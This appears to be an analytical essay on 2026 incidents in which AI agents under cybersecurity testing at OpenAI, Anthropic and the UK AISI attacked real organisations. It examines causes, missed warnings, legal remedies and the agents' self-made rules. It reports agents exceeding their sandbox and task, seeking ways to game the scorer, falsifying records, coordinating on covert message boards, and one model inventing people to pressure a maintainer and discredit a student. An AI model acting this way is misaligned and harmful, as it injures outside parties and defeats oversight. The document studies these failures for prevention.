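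The agents mostly wanted a better test score. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks soon worked out what the flag must be, but they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about this scorer. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, though the investigators relied on an AI to classify the agents' reasoning and had no time to check its work closely. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flag they already had.

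Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about its internal systems led OpenAI's staff to the test, and on 20 July the two companies found they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

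In four of the runs, the imaginary target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

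In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

The earliest of these attacks dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. That caution is warranted because Mythos 5, though newer than Opus 4.7, went on to deceive real people in a British test that week.

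### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and left them connected to the internet so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

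In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, credits Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, with warning the maintainer. The agent then used a fake account to try to discredit Demir.

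AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

| Tester | Attack began | Tester noticed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July (Hugging Face) | 19 July | 21 July |
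| Anthropic | April | 23 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |

All three organisations went public within about a week of noticing a problem. The longest delay was the roughly three months Anthropic took to discover its first break-in.

### Attackers without a grudge

Security engineers would have expected much of this, because a strong search for solutions can strain a system as an attacker would, even without hostile intent. OpenAI's o1-preview had already found a small weakness of this kind in 2024.

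There is little sign that the agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to cause harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, describes such behavior as "genie behavior", since a genie in a story may grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

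The agents' lack of malice helps us understand them, but it makes little difference to a defender. Someone who asked why OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face probably wouldn't have guessed that they were looking for information about a scorer that didn't exist. Asking what the agents could reach would have been more useful.

The lessons OpenAI and AISI have since drawn are fairly traditional, and a security engineer could have recommended them before the tests began. OpenAI wants several safeguards that work independently, so that one undiscovered flaw can't defeat them all. AISI will require its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

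Shlegeris's argument about insider threats matched events less well. He thought a scheming AI would get few attempts, because its position would become much worse once its developer caught it. But when OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 27 June, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym, the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, so the agents faced no consequences at first.

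Employers also rely on most insiders being loyal. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. None of the agents whose records the investigators studied told a human. If 700 human burglars each had a 1% chance of going to the police, the chance that none of them did would be below one in a thousand. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered raising the alarm.

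Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read during the investigation, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though some of the attackers were copies of the same model. They found mistakes in its work and thought it was often too charitable to the agents. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

These cases also bear on Pope's argument that training doesn't work against its designers the way an attacker does. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had used improvised message boards during training since May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company considers the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. If training did encourage the behaviour, Pope was correct that developers need to get training right, but they would still have needed a secure sandbox in case it went wrong.

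### Impossible tasks and missed warnings

Safety engineers would have started with the tasks. Just as they ask what happens when a pipe has no flow, they would have asked what an agent does when its task has no solution. If 10,000 agents split ExploitGym's tasks evenly, 3,000 to 4,000 would get an impossible one. An incident could start if only a few of those agents looked for another way to pass.

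Two months earlier, on 8 May, an agent that OpenAI was training got a spreadsheet task that relied on files it couldn't open. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident. The agent spent a long time on it and tried to break through to the internet.

AISI had a similar problem. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so fixing impossible tasks would probably have reduced the risk without removing it.

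The sandboxes at OpenAI also shared a weakness. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all relied on one internal service for installing software, and the agents used it to leave messages for one another. The service connected sandboxes that should have been separate, much as the tsunami at Fukushima reached generators that should have backed one another up.

Several warnings came before the attack:

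- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some unauthorised internet access.
- On 27 June staff linked a security alert to ExploitGym agents but let the run continue.
- On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the software service made it crash. Staff then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.
- On 7 July, after two days of repairs, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Agents had a new message board by the following day.

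Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its importance when they made the repairs in early July. Similarly, news of the United crew's near miss hadn't reached other airlines before the TWA crash of 1974. OpenAI's repairs addressed the security flaw, but many agents still had impossible tasks and therefore a reason to look for another flaw.

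Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. To judge fairly whether staff should have stopped the run in June, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Restarting the tests in July is harder to defend because by then staff knew agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own system.

Anthropic's case looks more like an ordinary industrial accident. An electrician checks that a wire is dead before touching it, even if a colleague says the power is off. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before testing would have helped reveal the mistake. Telling the models clearly which systems they could attack would probably have helped too.

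An occasional audit wouldn't have been enough. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 300 runs chosen at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing one. Anthropic found them by searching all the relevant runs for signs of internet access.

Safety engineering is less suited to agents that interfere with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small experiments, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. Even so, AI accident investigators have to consider whether an agent has altered the records, a problem air crash investigators rarely face with an aircraft's flight recorder. They would need help from security engineers to keep records that agents can't change.

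Aviation's confidential reporting system suggests another improvement. Developers could give agents a way to raise the alarm, since some agents considered doing so but didn't see how. Agents might not use it, however. None of them went looking for a way to report the attack, and at least one thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its job.

### How typical these cases are

These incidents are known because the organisations noticed them and published accounts. A developer that kept poor records or did not publish its incidents would appear to have had none. The cases therefore do not show which company has the safest models.

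The incidents don't give a reliable failure rate. Agents attacked outsiders in about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed, and took unauthorised action in about one in 12 of AISI's runs. AISI had intentionally provided internet access and used a difficult task, so the difference may be due more to the tests than to the models.

Even within AISI's test, the numbers are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten bad runs, about a fifth of the 43 runs it took part in. But one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one bad run could make the next more likely, and the nine aren't independent evidence.

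Everyday users also have protections that these tests lacked. OpenAI and Anthropic believe their normal safeguards would have detected or blocked the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would probably have stopped many of the actions, though they didn't test this. But a filter against hacking would have done little to protect PocketOS, because its agent already had enough access to delete the firm's database.

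It is also uncertain whether the models believed their targets were real. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation, and AISI says its evidence on this question is mixed. An agent that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is imaginary needs better information, but knowingly attacking a real company is a more serious problem. Opus 4.7 and many of OpenAI's agents seem to have done the latter.

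### What law could do to the companies

A person who did what these agents did would probably have committed a crime. But hacking offences usually require intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intended to break into another organisation. As Kolt's work on intent suggests, criminal law is hard to apply when the software chose the target and the people responsible didn't know about it.

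Negligence law fits better, since a victim would only have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care. But courts give weight to industry practice, which could protect a careless tester, because AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters had been common in tests of advanced models. After the reports of July and August 2026, a developer would find it much harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. OpenAI might have struggled to argue this even in July, given the warnings it had received in May and June.

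Reporting rules would have helped less than they might seem to. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so it would not have exposed an attack that went unnoticed from April to July. All three organisations went public within 15 days of discovery anyway. California's definition of a critical incident also focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover these break-ins.

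A stronger law could require companies to keep complete records and check them for attacks on outsiders. It could also give investigators powers that they now have to negotiate. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and couldn't run the main model themselves. They stand by their conclusions but admit that, when making some editing decisions, they considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

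A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that the law require it for serious incidents if companies didn't offer it.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months. The review of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover either question, so OpenAI's explanation of the causes still needs independent confirmation.

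Government ownership didn't prevent the British incident. AISI exists to find dangers in other organisations' models. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as they improved. An aviation-style investigator for AI would need authority over public testers as well as companies.

### Whether the agents treated any rule as binding

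None of this shows that the agents themselves respected the law. OpenAI's agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote about whether to join the attack, the agents mention scope and ethics but not law.

A few agents did hold back. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another continued but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Anthropic's research model stopped when it realised its target was real. These examples are encouraging, but we can't tell from them whether the agents were thinking about anything like a legal duty.

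The agents followed their own rules more readily, though not consistently. On the message board, an agent could announce a "HOLD" to stop others from interfering with shared work, or a "VETO" to block a proposal. When one agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked system, it asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent seems to have obeyed. Agents also began signing some messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity.

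Some of these procedures were poor. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody did. Other agents ignored holds. Even so, the board had several features of a simple legal order, including public rules and a way to object. It helped hundreds of agents work together without a human in charge.

The agents were less selfish than the reasoning models that became free-riders in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others. The investigators saw no agents trying to free-ride.

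None of this did much to protect Hugging Face. One agent found credentials for another company's systems, noted that the board hadn't prohibited their use, and concluded that it was free to see what they could access. Hanson hoped robots would apply the same law to people as to one another, but these agents had rules for settling conflicts among themselves, and the people they were robbing had no say in them.

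The comparison has limits, because these agents mostly ran on the same model and had the same goal, which made cooperation easier than it would be for AIs with different goals. The board also lasted less than two weeks before OpenAI shut it down.
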